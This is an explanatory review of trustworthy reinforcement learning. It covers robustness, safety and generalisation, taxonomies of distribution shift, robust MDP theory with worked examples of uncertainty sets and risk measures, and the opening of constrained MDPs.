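# Trustworthy reinforcement learning: robustness, safety and generalisation, and how each is tested

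## Reinforcement learning, its three vulnerabilities and how methods are classified

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have applied it to video games, robots, driving, traffic signals and healthcare. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Research on *trustworthy* reinforcement learning deals with what happens when such a system has to work outside ideal conditions. The system can fail on robustness, if a disturbance to its inputs or surroundings ruins its performance; on safety, if it breaks a limit it should have respected; or on generalisation, if it does badly in an environment unlike any in its training.

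### A robot that learns to walk

One example covers the basic terms: a two-legged robot that learns to walk in a simulator and must later walk on real ground.

The learning system is called the *agent*. At each short time step, the simulated world is in some *state*, which includes the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt of the body and the shape of the floor. The agent receives an observation of that state, which may be complete or limited to what the sensors pick up. It then chooses an *action*, which sets how hard to drive each motor. The simulator computes the next state and gives the agent a *reward*, which is a single number. The designer might award one point for every centimetre forward and subtract fifty for a fall. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations into actions. It is written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. In current systems the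 policy is normally a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters.

A single reward is a poor guide, because a lunge that gains ground now may end in a fall a second later. The agent therefore learns to maximise the *return*, the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now.

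The standard model of the task is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It specifies the states, the actions, the reward function, the probability of starting in each state, and the *transition dynamics* P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one given MDP.

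Maximising expected reward in one MDP leaves a policy vulnerable in three ways. The expectation covers only the randomness that the designer put into the simulator, so a sensor fault that nobody simulated does not affect the objective. Reward is the only thing maximised, so a policy can score well by sacrificing anything the reward leaves out. The objective is also defined on a single MDP, although the robot will walk in many places.

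### How the robot fails

When engineers copy the finished policy onto the physical robot, the tilt sensor may read two degrees off, or the floor may be wet. Whether the policy still works is a question of robustness, which *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review by Moos and colleagues, defines as the ability to cope with variations or uncertainty in one's environment. Some mismatch between simulator and robot is almost certain, since a simulator rarely captures every physical aspect of the machine. The review links this *sim-to-real gap* to a significant drop in performance on real systems, but engineers still train in simulation because physical trials are so expensive. Small errors can also grow, because neural networks are sensitive to slight changes in their input, and one bad step puts the robot in a posture it seldom practised, where the next step is likely to be worse.

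Now suppose that the gearboxes break above a certain joint force. If stamping hard gets it forward faster, the policy can exceed that force even in the simulator where it learned, with every sensor working and the floor dry. Safety therefore differs from robustness and generalisation in that a failure can occur when nothing has changed since training. Subtracting a penalty from the reward is difficult to get right, because the best policy still stamps if the penalty is too small and stands still if it is too large. Safe reinforcement learning therefore usually tracks a separate *cost*, a number added for each unsafe event, and sets a *cost limit* on the total. The formal model is a constrained MDP.

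Methods also differ in whether the limit must hold during training or only afterwards. A robot trained in simulation can break virtual gearboxes without doing any damage, provided that the finished policy stays within the limit. A robot that learns on its own hardware must stay within the limit during training as well, which is much harder.

The last failure occurs when the robot has only ever walked on flat floors and reaches a staircase. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trace this weakness partly to how the field tests policies. In most of machine learning, researchers test a model on data held back from training, but much reinforcement learning research scored a policy in the exact environment where it had trained, which rewarded memorisation. The resulting policies did badly when the environment changed slightly,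 and often failed when only the random seed for the starting conditions changed. *Zero-shot* in the title means that the agent does no further learning in the new environment.

### Where a change can enter

Faulty sensors, wet floors and staircases all count loosely as "distribution shift", a change in what generates the agent's experience. The phrase is too loose to be of much use, and a recent paper by Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, takes it apart. The paper starts from a single step of interaction: a state s, an observation o, an action a, a next state s′ and a reward r. The rules of probability, together with the Markov property, split the joint probability of these into five factors:

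p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor is a place where the world after training can differ from the world during it.

- *Initial state*, p(s). This is where the robot stands when an episode begins and how the scene around it looks. The unfamiliar staircase belongs here. The factor acts only at a reset, because every later state comes out of the step before.
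- *Observation*, p(o | s). The tilt sensor that reads two degrees off changes what the agent receives and leaves the body where it was.
- *Execution of the policy*, p(a | s, o). Engineers may round a network's numbers so that it fits on a small onboard chip, and the rounded network may choose differently from the original.
- *Transition dynamics*, p(s′ | s, a). On the mopped floor, the same push from the same posture leads somewhere else.
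- *Reward*, p(r | s, a, s′). The designer changes the scoring, or the equipment that measures progress develops a fault.

Some of these assignments are matters of convention. Wibowo and colleagues classify motor noise under dynamics, because *a* stands for the action the policy chose, before the noise. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for robust methods, models the same fault with a separate "action-disruptor", so two papers can test the same motor fault and report it under different names. The benchmark's "observation-disruptor" also corrupts the reward signal as well as the sensor readings.

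It matters which factor changes. Wibowo and colleagues recalculate some of that benchmark's results for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. A policy trained with a standard algorithm earned a return of 5,751 in undisturbed conditions. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the return to 3,790 (a 34 per cent loss) when applied to the actions and to 901 (an 84 per cent loss) when applied to the observations. Noise of the same numerical size may not be equally severe in both places, so these figures do not establish which kind is more dangerous. They do show that "robust to noise" means little unless the claim specifies where the noise is applied.

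The paper mainly proposes describing separately what changes, when it changes, and what an observer then sees. The five factors describe what changes. The change may happen between training and use, as when the real floor is slipperier than the simulated one from the first day. It may also happen during use, as when a motor wears out over a month, or at both times. The observer sees the consequences, such as a robot that falls more often, follows other paths or earns a lower return. Under the paper's stricter definition, a difference in such consequences is not necessarily a distribution shift, although many earlier definitions treat it as one, for instance by comparing the states visited in training and in use. A robot that is still learning visits new postures because its walking has improved, while every mechanism around it stays the same. Similarly, obstacles that move one cell per step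 under a fixed rule change the view at every step without any shift, whereas replacing that rule with one that moves them two cells per step is a shift.

Sometimes the cause of a change cannot be inferred from its effects. In one example from the paper, an agent starts 70 per cent of its episodes on the left and sees its position through an accurate camera. Later it starts only 30 per cent of them on the left, but the camera image is now mirrored. Two of the five factors have changed, yet the agent still sees "left" at the start of 70 per cent of its episodes. The observations look the same as before, at least until the agent moves and the image shifts in the wrong direction.

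Disagreement over the reward factor can largely be resolved by stating when the reward changes. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) excludes reward changes from the problem of robustness in use, on the ground that the reward function matters only in training. This is true of a policy frozen before release, but not of an agent that keeps learning after release. Corrupted rewards during training can also damage a policy before it is frozen.

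The joint-force limit is not one of the five factors. A policy can exceed the limit even when none of the factors change, so even a complete list of shifts would miss some failures.

### The classification of Xu and colleagues

Research on robustness, safety and generalisation developed as separate literatures, each with its own surveys. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) joined them in one scheme in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*. They observed that a self-driving car needs all three, because it must withstand tampering with its cameras, avoid collisions, and drive in cities and seasons that its training did not include. Their survey sorts the methods as follows.

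| Aim | Class of method | What the methods do |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversaries | Train the agent against an opponent or attack that disturbs its observations, actions or surroundings |
| | Relaxation | Compute a guaranteed floor for the return under any permitted disturbance, and train to raise it |
| | Regularisation | Add a term to training that, for example, discourages sharp changes of action after small changes of input |
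| | Constrained optimisation | Search for the worst environment within a set distance of the nominal one, and train for it |
| | Model estimation | Build models of the surroundings, or of the true reward, and refine them as data arrive |
| | Test-time defence | Leave training alone; detect attacks, or choose cautious actions, while the policy runs |
| Safety | Primal-dual | Put a price on cost and adjust the price until the policy meets the limit |
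| | Uncertainty-aware | Estimate what the agent does not yet know, and allow for it when choosing actions |
| | Prior knowledge | Use known physics or rules to keep exploration safe, for example by correcting unsafe actions |
| Generalisation | Environment design | Choose, vary or generate the environments used in training |
| | System learning | Learn the causes or structure that environments have in common |
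| | Online adaptation | Identify the new environment during use and adjust to it |

Adversaries and relaxation both estimate the agent's return under the worst disturbance, but adversaries give an upper bound on that return and relaxation gives a lower bound. Suppose that the worst sensor error within some permitted range would cut the robot's return to 40. An attack might find an error that cuts it to 55. That proves the worst-case return is 55 or lower, and the agent can train against the attack, but a better attack may exist. Relaxation replaces the exact problem with an easier one whose answer is certain to be pessimistic, and might yield 25. The robot is then guaranteed a return of at least 25, but it may be much more cautious than necessary.

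The term "constrained optimisation" can also be confusing, because safe methods use constraints too. In robustness methods, the constraint limits the simulated disturbance, such as how slippery the floor can become, whereas in safety methods it limits the robot's behaviour.

The safety classes do not cover every method, so Xu and colleagues group the rest under "other approaches". These include a separate recovery policy that steers the agent out of danger and a "safety teacher" that steps in when the learner breaks a constraint.

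Xu and colleagues also divide the three groups of methods on different principles. They classify robust methods mostly by mathematical technique, and generalisation methods by the point at which they intervene: in the training environments, in what the agent learns about them, or during use. They also arrange the generalisation studies in a grid. The rows are the parts of the MDP that can vary (observation, initial state, dynamics or reward), and the columns separate test environments drawn from the training distribution, from a different one, or from one that keeps changing. The grid resembles the "what" and "when" of Wibowo and colleagues, but it came four years earlier and leaves out the execution of the policy. Most of the studies fall in the dynamics row, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the popularity of transferring robots from simulation to reality. The observation and reward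 rows contain far fewer studies.

### Other ways to divide the same methods

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a newer library and benchmark, cuts across these classes by grouping robust methods according to what they alter. *Learner-centric* methods alter the objective or the update rule but not the source of experience, while *data-centric* methods alter the experience from which the agent learns. When the agent learns by live interaction, Chen and colleagues call data-centric methods *environment-centric*, because the new experience comes from a deliberately perturbed simulator. Methods that combine robustness with a cost limit form a separate family.

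RARL and ATLA show how the two classifications differ. RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning) trains a walking agent together with a second agent that pushes it, while ATLA trains the agent together with a second network that falsifies its observations. Xu and colleagues class both as training with an adversary. Chen and colleagues class RARL as environment-centric, because the pushes alter the physics that generates experience, and ATLA as learner-centric, because only the policy's input changes. This newer classification would be more useful to an engineer who cannot modify a simulator's physics, while the older one would better suit someone who wants to know whether a method faces an intelligent opponent or random variation. Chen and colleagues also record which kind of shift each method targets, though in their tests the stated target did not reliably predict where a method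 did best.

Surveys of a single topic go deeper, and each classifies methods in its own way. Moos and colleagues sort robust methods by what the adversary controls: the transition probabilities, an external force, the agent's actions or its observations. This classification suits an engineer who already knows which part will fail. Its weakness, as they note, is that robustness extends only to the variations the adversary can produce. For example, an agent trained against external forces has no guarantee of coping with a faulty sensor.

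Kirk and colleagues sort methods for generalisation by how they handle the difference between training and test environments. Some methods reduce it by making the training environments more like those the agent will meet. Others accept it and build a policy that relies only on features that will stay the same, or that adjusts as it goes. The rest address problems specific to reinforcement learning, such as the way the data keep changing as the policy improves. Their zero-shot rule is narrower than the definition in Xu and colleagues because it forbids extra training in the test environment. A robot may adjust to the stairs within a single episode but may not practise on them first. Xu and colleagues allow a number of learning steps in the new environment, and zero-shot is the special case of none. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*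 (2022), a paper on robot control, makes the same distinction between robust methods, which produce one fixed policy for all conditions, and adaptive methods, which change the policy after a few trials. Comparing scores from the two kinds of test would favour the agents that were allowed to practise.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, organises the field around five questions: how to find a safe policy, how much data that takes, what applications exist, which benchmarks are fair, and what difficulties remain. It divides algorithms into model-based and model-free, according to whether the agent has or learns a model of how its world responds. It also collects definitions of safety that do not agree. In one, people label states as unsafe and a safe agent never enters them. In another, a safe agent can always return to any state it has visited, so it can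 recover from any mistake. In a third, a safe agent acts, reasons and generalises in accordance with human desires, which is a much broader requirement than a limit on joint force.

An older division, from a 2015 survey by García and Fernández, separates methods that change what the agent optimises from methods that change how it explores, as summarised in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). According to Gu and colleagues, the first group's criteria include worst-case performance and a limit on cost. The 2015 survey thus treated worst-case performance as part of safety, while the scheme of Xu and colleagues, seven years later, uses it to define robustness.

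### How well the three headings hold up

RARL is a good test of the scheme because Xu and colleagues list the same algorithm twice. Under robustness, it appears as training with an adversary, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Under generalisation, it appears as environment design, on the reasoning that an adversary that keeps producing new disturbances in effect sets the agent a curriculum.

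EPOpt falls under even more categories. As the survey describes it, EPOpt trains a policy to perform well across an ensemble of simulated models, then refines the ensemble with data from the environment where the policy will be used. Xu and colleagues cite it under robustness for model estimation. Under generalisation, they cite it both as a forerunner of *domain randomisation* (training across many simulators whose physics or appearance varies at random) and as an example of online adaptation. They class domain randomisation as a generalisation method, while *RobustRLlib* includes it among its robust methods.

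Kirk and colleagues classify robust reinforcement learning as a sub-problem of generalisation and describe RARL as adversarial domain randomisation. There is a good case for this, since a slippery floor is another environment, and a policy that copes with it has generalised to it. But researchers still have to decide whether a rare and very dangerous floor should dominate training or count in proportion to how often it occurs, and the term "generalisation" does not specify which.

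Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their closing discussion that robustness, safety and generalisation overlap. They hypothesise that resistance to sensor noise is generalisation to states close to those seen in training. They also hypothesise that safety depends on robustness and generalisation, because a policy that stays within its safety limit under clean conditions may exceed it under attack. They call for more work on these connections.

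A more serious limitation is that the scheme takes the reward as given. Xu and colleagues state that they assume human preferences have been settled beforehand, and they leave explanation, privacy, ethics and human trust to an outlook section. Suppose the designer rewards forward movement of the robot's head, and the robot learns to walk bent double. It may walk this way on wet floors and new staircases without exceeding the permitted joint force, and so pass every test of robustness, safety and generalisation. Robust methods for rewards do not help, because they recover a correct reward from a corrupted signal, and here the reward itself is wrong. The cost can be wrong too, since a limit on joint force does not protect a bystander whom nobody thought to include. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* points to two test suites that probe this kind of error, AI Safety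 Gridworlds and SafeLife, which test for badly specified goals and for side effects. Xu and colleagues list AI Safety Gridworlds as a testing ground for safe algorithms, but none of their twelve classes is for methods that check whether the reward was right.

What survives is a difference in the question put to a policy, even where the algorithm is the same. In the notation of the field, with J for expected return:

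- robustness: maximise over policies the *minimum* of J over an uncertainty set of possible disturbances or environments (a robust MDP, when what varies is the dynamics or rewards);
- safety: maximise J *subject to* expected total cost ≤ κ, the cost limit;
- generalisation: maximise the *average* of J over a distribution of test environments (a contextual MDP, a family of MDPs indexed by some feature such as friction).

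These can lead to different choices of policy. An example with invented numbers has three gaits and three surfaces, with a limit of one joint-force violation per episode on average. The surfaces are equally likely, and none appeared in training.

| Gait | Concrete | Gravel | Wet tile | Average return | Worst return | Average violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 80 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 4 |
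| Braced | 60 | 60 | 54 | 58 | 54 | 3 |
| Soft | 65 | 50 | 35 | 50 | 35 | 0.8 |

The fast gait has the highest average score, while the braced gait has the highest worst-case score. The braced gait scores 40 points lower than the fast gait on concrete but 24 points higher on wet tile. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the robot meets wet tile and how serious a fall there would be. Only the soft gait meets the limit, though it has the lowest average of the three.

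The criteria can also be combined. An average of 0.8 violations could mean none on concrete, none on gravel and 2.4 on wet tile. The soft gait would then meet its limit overall but break it on the surface where the robot is most likely to be in difficulty. Requiring the limit to hold on every surface in the set is stricter than requiring robustness or safety alone. The separate robust safe family in *RobustRLlib* addresses this requirement.

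## Robustness in theory: planning for the worst model

We could find the worst surface for each gait by comparing three columns in a table. Most real problems, however, have infinitely many possible environments, and the return in each depends on a long sequence of decisions. Much of the theory of robust MDPs is about what engineers must assume for a computer to find the worst case.

The original motive was statistical. Planners seldom know the transition probabilities of an MDP and have to estimate them from records. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warned that the best policy may be very sensitive to these probabilities, and that the estimates are often far from accurate. A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition dynamics that might be the true ones, so the max-min objective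 becomes

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P) ]

with J again the expected return. The lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, present this as a game. The agent commits itself to a policy, and an imaginary opponent, "nature", then picks the dynamics under which that policy does worst. Nobody supposes that floors are malicious; the opponent is a device for computing a minimum.

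### From one decision to many

Suppose that a courier can take either of two routes and earns nothing if the delivery fails.

| Route | Payment | Estimated success | Lowest plausible success | Estimated earnings | Worst-case earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 7.2 |

An ordinary planner takes route A and a robust planner takes route B. Route B is worse than route A by 1.4 if the estimates are right, and better by 1.2 if the worst case is true. If route B succeeds 95 per cent of the time, as estimated, route A is better whenever its success rate is above 76 per cent. The robust criterion does not take into account how likely that is.

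With many decisions in a row, planners use a recursion. Let v(s) be the best return that the agent can expect from state s onwards. In an ordinary MDP, v satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each term is the reward for getting there plus the discounted value of being there. To make the equation robust, split the return into the first step and everything after it. From s′ onwards the agent faces another robust problem, worth v(s′) by definition. Now assume that nature's choice of probabilities at this state and action leaves its choices elsewhere free. Nature can then do its worst on the first step, taking the later values as given, and the agent picks the action whose worst case is best:

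v(s) = max over a of [ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ] ]

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of permitted next-state distributions for state s and action a. To solve the equation, a computer starts from any guess for v, such as zero everywhere, substitutes it into the right-hand side and repeats with the result. The error shrinks each round because, if two guesses differ by at most d in any state, the sums differ by at most γd, and taking a minimum and then a maximum cannot widen the gap. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to below one per cent of its initial size. With the same discount factor, a courier who makes one trip a day gets a worst-case value of 7.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 72 from route B and 60 from route A.

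Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits the first efficient versions of the update to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published separately in 2005. Nilim and El Ghaoui's shorter conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that for some useful sets the inner minimum reduces to a search over a single number. Robust planning to accuracy ε then takes only about log(1/ε) times as long as ordinary planning.

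They also compared letting nature pick the dynamics once with letting it pick again at every step. A fixed but unknown floor suggests the first version, but the recursion allows the second, which gives nature more power. In a discounted problem with no final step, both versions have the same value. With a final step, the difference in value shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

### Rectangularity and its price

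The derivation required nature's choices in different places to be independent. This property is called *rectangularity* because the set of possible models is then a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. If the choices are independent for every state and action, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. If they are independent across states but linked across actions within a state, it is s-rectangular.

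With an s-rectangular set, the only optimal policies may be random ones. Suppose that a prize lies behind the left door with probability p and behind the right door with probability 1 − p, where p could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that always opens the same door may never win, while one that tosses a coin wins half the time whatever p is. An (s,a)-rectangular set always has an optimal policy that is not random, so each update only has to compare one worst case per action. An s-rectangular set links the actions, so each update has to find the mixture of actions with the best worst-case result. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that evaluating this update can take too much computation for practical use. The 2026 paper on efficient algorithms reduces each update to a few simpler problems for a broad class of s-rectangular sets.

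Without any rectangularity, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that this holds even for convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members. Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that evaluating the worst case is hard even when the agent has no decisions to make.

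A traveller moves between n cities joined by one-way roads, starting at home and earning 1 on every visit there. Nature, the adversary, chooses the probability of taking each road so as to keep the traveller away from home. The probabilities on the roads into each city must add up to one, as must those on the roads out. Under this rule, the average time between visits home cannot exceed n steps, and the traveller's expected discounted return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). Nature can reduce the return to this bound only if some route visits every city once before coming home. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a route exists, which is an NP-hard problem. The rule about arrivals makes the problem hard because it ties the exit probabilities of each city to those of the others. Without it, nature could set each city's exit probabilities separately, and finding the worst case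 would mean solving an ordinary MDP, which a computer can do quickly.

The drawback of rectangularity is that it allows combinations that cannot occur. Suppose a delivery drone flies out and back in a wind of unknown strength t, between 0 and 1. The outward leg succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.3t and the homeward leg with probability 0.9 − 0.3t. Half of all flights are outward, so the average success rate is 0.75 in any wind. A rectangular set allows t = 0 on the way out and t = 1 on the way back, a headwind in both directions, so the worst-case average falls to 0.6. A planner using this worst case would choose a van with a success rate of 0.7, even though the drone's average is higher in any wind.

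In general, a cleverer recursion cannot avoid this. Grand-Clément proves that the robust update gives the right answer for every reward function, discount factor and starting distribution only if the set is s-rectangular after any missing mixtures have been added. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the non-rectangular case as "very unwieldy", because the recursion relies on errors shrinking at each step and they no longer do.

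### Measuring the set, and the link with regularisation

Most uncertainty sets contain every distribution within some distance of the estimate, and the choice of distance determines what nature can do.

The *total variation* between two distributions is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. Suppose the next state is worth 10, 5 or 0, with estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average of 6.5. If the true distribution can differ from this estimate by a total variation of 0.1, then in the worst case 0.1 of the probability moves from the best state to the worst, and the average falls to 5.5.

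*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how badly one distribution fits data drawn from another. It is not symmetric, and the order matters for events that nobody has seen. In the relative-entropy version described by Nilim and El Ghaoui, nature cannot assign probability to an outcome that has none in the reference distribution. Their likelihood version reverses the order, so with a limit of 0.05, nature can assign nearly five per cent to an outcome absent from the records. A planner worried about a fault that has never happened would want the likelihood version.

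*Wasserstein distance* also accounts for how far the probability moves. Moving probability from an upright robot to a slightly tilted one gives a small distance, and moving the same amount to a fallen one gives a large distance, whereas total variation is the same for both. The designer must supply a sensible measure of how far apart the states are.

The total-variation example also links robustness to the penalty terms used in regularisation. The worst case was the ordinary average minus 0.1 × (10 − 0). As long as the best state has enough probability to shift to the worst, the robust update is the ordinary update with a penalty on the spread of the next states' values. A similar penalty appears when the rewards are uncertain. If the vector of errors in the rewards for a state's actions has length at most α, the worst case is the ordinary expected reward minus α times √(Σ π(a | s)²). That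 penalty is α for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71α for one that splits evenly between two, so guarding against wrong rewards favours some randomness. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) is one of the papers that use this connection. Using a penalty can avoid an explicit search for the worst model, but a penalty chosen for convenience may correspond to a set of environments that an engineer would not have chosen.

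### Uncertainty about distributions

A *distributionally robust* MDP adds information about how often each model occurs. Nature now chooses a probability distribution over possible dynamics from a set of them. Xu and colleagues report that this formulation tends to give less conservative policies. Many papers use the term more loosely, for any robust MDP whose uncertainty set surrounds an estimated distribution.

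Suppose the courier knows that each route succeeds at its estimated rate on good days and at its lowest rate on bad days, and that at most a fifth of days are bad. On average, route A then succeeds at least 84 per cent of the time and earns at least 8.4. Route B earns at least 7.52, so the cautious courier goes back to route A.

Grand-Clément shows that if nature draws new dynamics at every step, independently for each state, only the average dynamics affect the expected return. If the set of possible averages is convex and closed, the extra layer is then unnecessary, because the problem is an ordinary robust MDP over that set. The courier became bolder because the set of averages is smaller, with a floor of 0.84 instead of 0.6. If nature draws the dynamics once and keeps them, the equivalence no longer holds, and the problem is generally intractable even with only two candidate models whose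 probabilities are known.

### How much data robust learning needs

So far the planner has been given its estimates, but a learner has to collect data to form them. The standard way to measure how much data it needs assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes the basic method, in which the learner draws N samples for every pair of state and action, uses the observed frequencies as its estimated dynamics, and plans with them. The *sample complexity* is the total number of draws needed for a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible in every state. A robust learner can use the same samples but plan with the robust update.

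Preparing for many environments can take less data than preparing for one when total variation defines the set of environments. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values in an ordinary MDP can differ by up to 100. But if a tenth of the transition probability can be moved to any state, then in the worst case the agent always goes to the worst state with probability at least 0.1. The gap between the best and worst values then cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9. Errors in the estimated probabilities do less harm when the values they multiply are closer together.

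Other sets make learning harder because they magnify rare events. If a set allows any probability to grow by a factor of up to 100, an accident with a probability of 1 in 100 can dominate the worst case. The whole estimate then depends on the ten or so accidents in a thousand samples.

In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) proved that whether robustness requires more data depends on how the uncertainty set is defined. With total-variation sets, the hardest robust problems need no more data than the hardest ordinary ones. With sets based on chi-squared divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, they can need far more.

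These results assume the uncertainty set has a fixed size, as it would if it described a real change such as motor wear. More data from a new motor would not shrink a set meant to cover a worn one. If the set describes only the planner's ignorance, however, its width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the number of records N grows, and the policy becomes less cautious.

### Are worst-case policies too cautious?

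The usual complaint against robust MDPs is that they sacrifice everyday performance to guard against a model that may be very improbable. The complaint is stronger in the drone example, where that model is impossible. Defenders reply that the problem is the choice of uncertainty set, and they offer several ways to choose a better one.

The most straightforward way to choose the set is to fit it to data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the 2013 paper by Wiesemann and colleagues, uses past observations to build a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, and then finds the policy with the best worst-case return over that region. With at least the same probability, the policy achieves that return or better. If the courier's estimate for route A came from nine successes in ten trips, a standard 95 per cent confidence bound would give a lower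 limit of about 0.6. Ninety successes in a hundred would raise the limit to about 0.84, and the robust courier would choose route A.

The shape of the fitted set matters as well as its size. Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that separate intervals for each probability represent statistical error poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They prefer a likelihood region, which excludes combinations of errors that the data make implausible. Their recursion loses some of this benefit because the region limits the total error across all states, but to make the problem rectangular, they allow the error in every state to reach that total limit.

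Coupled sets link nature's choices across states, which can rule out the drone facing two headwinds at once. In a *factor model*, or r-rectangular set, all the transition distributions are fixed mixtures of a few unknown ones. Grand-Clément proves that, if rewards do not depend on the next state, removing these links does not change the worst case for any fixed policy that ignores history. Each unknown factor is bad for the agent in the same way wherever it appears, so nature never has to trade one state off against another, as it does with the wind. If rewards do depend on the next state, the links can matter, but evaluating the worst case is NP-hard even with a single factor. Grand-Clément found the proof of this with ChatGPT.

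Another coupled model, "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many times nature may depart from the estimate. Suppose the courier makes ten trips, with no discounting, and at most two can be bad. Always taking route A guarantees 8 × 9 + 2 × 6 = 84, compared with 75.2 for route B. Route A keeps its advantage with up to five bad trips. The recursion still works if the state includes a count of the bad trips so far, but the agent has to know that count. It cannot tell from one failed delivery whether the odds were bad that day or the courier was unlucky. Grand-Clément considers the need to know the count an important limitation of *k-rectangular* sets, the general class that includes this model.

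Risk measures let the designer set the degree of caution with a single number. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction λ of outcomes. For a single decision, maximising CVaR is the same as solving a robust problem in which nature may multiply any probability by up to 1/λ. With λ = 0.25, route A's failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so it earns 6, which happens to match the original worst case, while route B earns 6.4. With λ = 0.5, route A earns 8 and route B earns 7.2. The courier therefore does better on route B when λ is below 0.3 and on route A when it is above.

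Over many decisions, CVaR can be applied either to the total return or afresh at every step. Applying it to the total return is easy to interpret, but the equivalent uncertainty set links whole histories and is generally hard to optimise over. Applying it at every step restores the robust update, with an (s,a)-rectangular set, but is harder to interpret. The result can depend on when rewards arrive, even if the distribution of the total is the same. It can also be very cautious. With λ = 0.1, the probability that ten independent steps all fall in their worst tenth is one in ten billion.

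An agent can also be too cautious because it ignores experience. If the prize in the two-door example is always behind the same door, an agent that tosses a coin every time expects a return of 5 with γ = 0.9. An agent that tosses a coin once, sees the result and then always opens the right door expects 9.5. Grand-Clément uses a similar example to show that the best robust policy may need memory. The standard theory avoids this complication by assuming a convex set, which allows the probability to be one half, where there is nothing to learn. That assumption makes a fixed policy optimal, but it poorly describes a robot that could find out within a few steps that the floor is wet.

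Fitting the set to data is the most convincing of these replies when records exist and the future resembles them. The others require the designer to know something about how the errors are linked or how often they occur, and without that knowledge the caution is hard to avoid.

### What the theorems leave out

Every guarantee in this theory holds only if the true environment is in the set. If a bridge closes and route B's success rate falls to 0.5, the robust courier earns 4 a trip, while route A may still earn 9. The worst-case figure of 7.2 no longer applies, and the theory sets no limit on how far earnings can fall below it. Enlarging the set covers more environments but makes the policy more cautious, and no theorem shows which disturbances have been overlooked.

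The guarantee also applies only to the average return. Under the worst permitted model for route B, the courier earns either 8 or nothing on each trip, and one trip in ten earns nothing. Similarly, a robot with a high worst-case average return may still fall over in some episodes.

The standard model assumes that the agent sees the true state, so it can account for a slippery floor, which changes the dynamics, but a faulty tilt sensor needs a different theory. The model also usually assumes that the rewards are known. If rewards and dynamics are both uncertain and rewards may depend on the next state, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard when the uncertainty sets are convex and s-rectangular.

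The exact results that Grand-Clément collects hold when there are finitely many states and actions and a computer can solve the inner minimum to any accuracy. But a walking robot has continuous joint angles and a neural network for a policy. Practical methods only approximate the minimum, for example by training an adversary to search for it, so they lose the guarantee.

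## Safety in theory: maximising reward under a limit on cost

A robot can keep its return high on every permitted floor and still wreck its gearboxes by stamping. A constrained MDP rules this out with a cost limit. In the general form that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) give in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, there may be several cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the task is to

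maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ κ

where J is again the expected return, κ the cost limit and J_C the expected total cost. Designers often discount later costs in the same way as later rewards.

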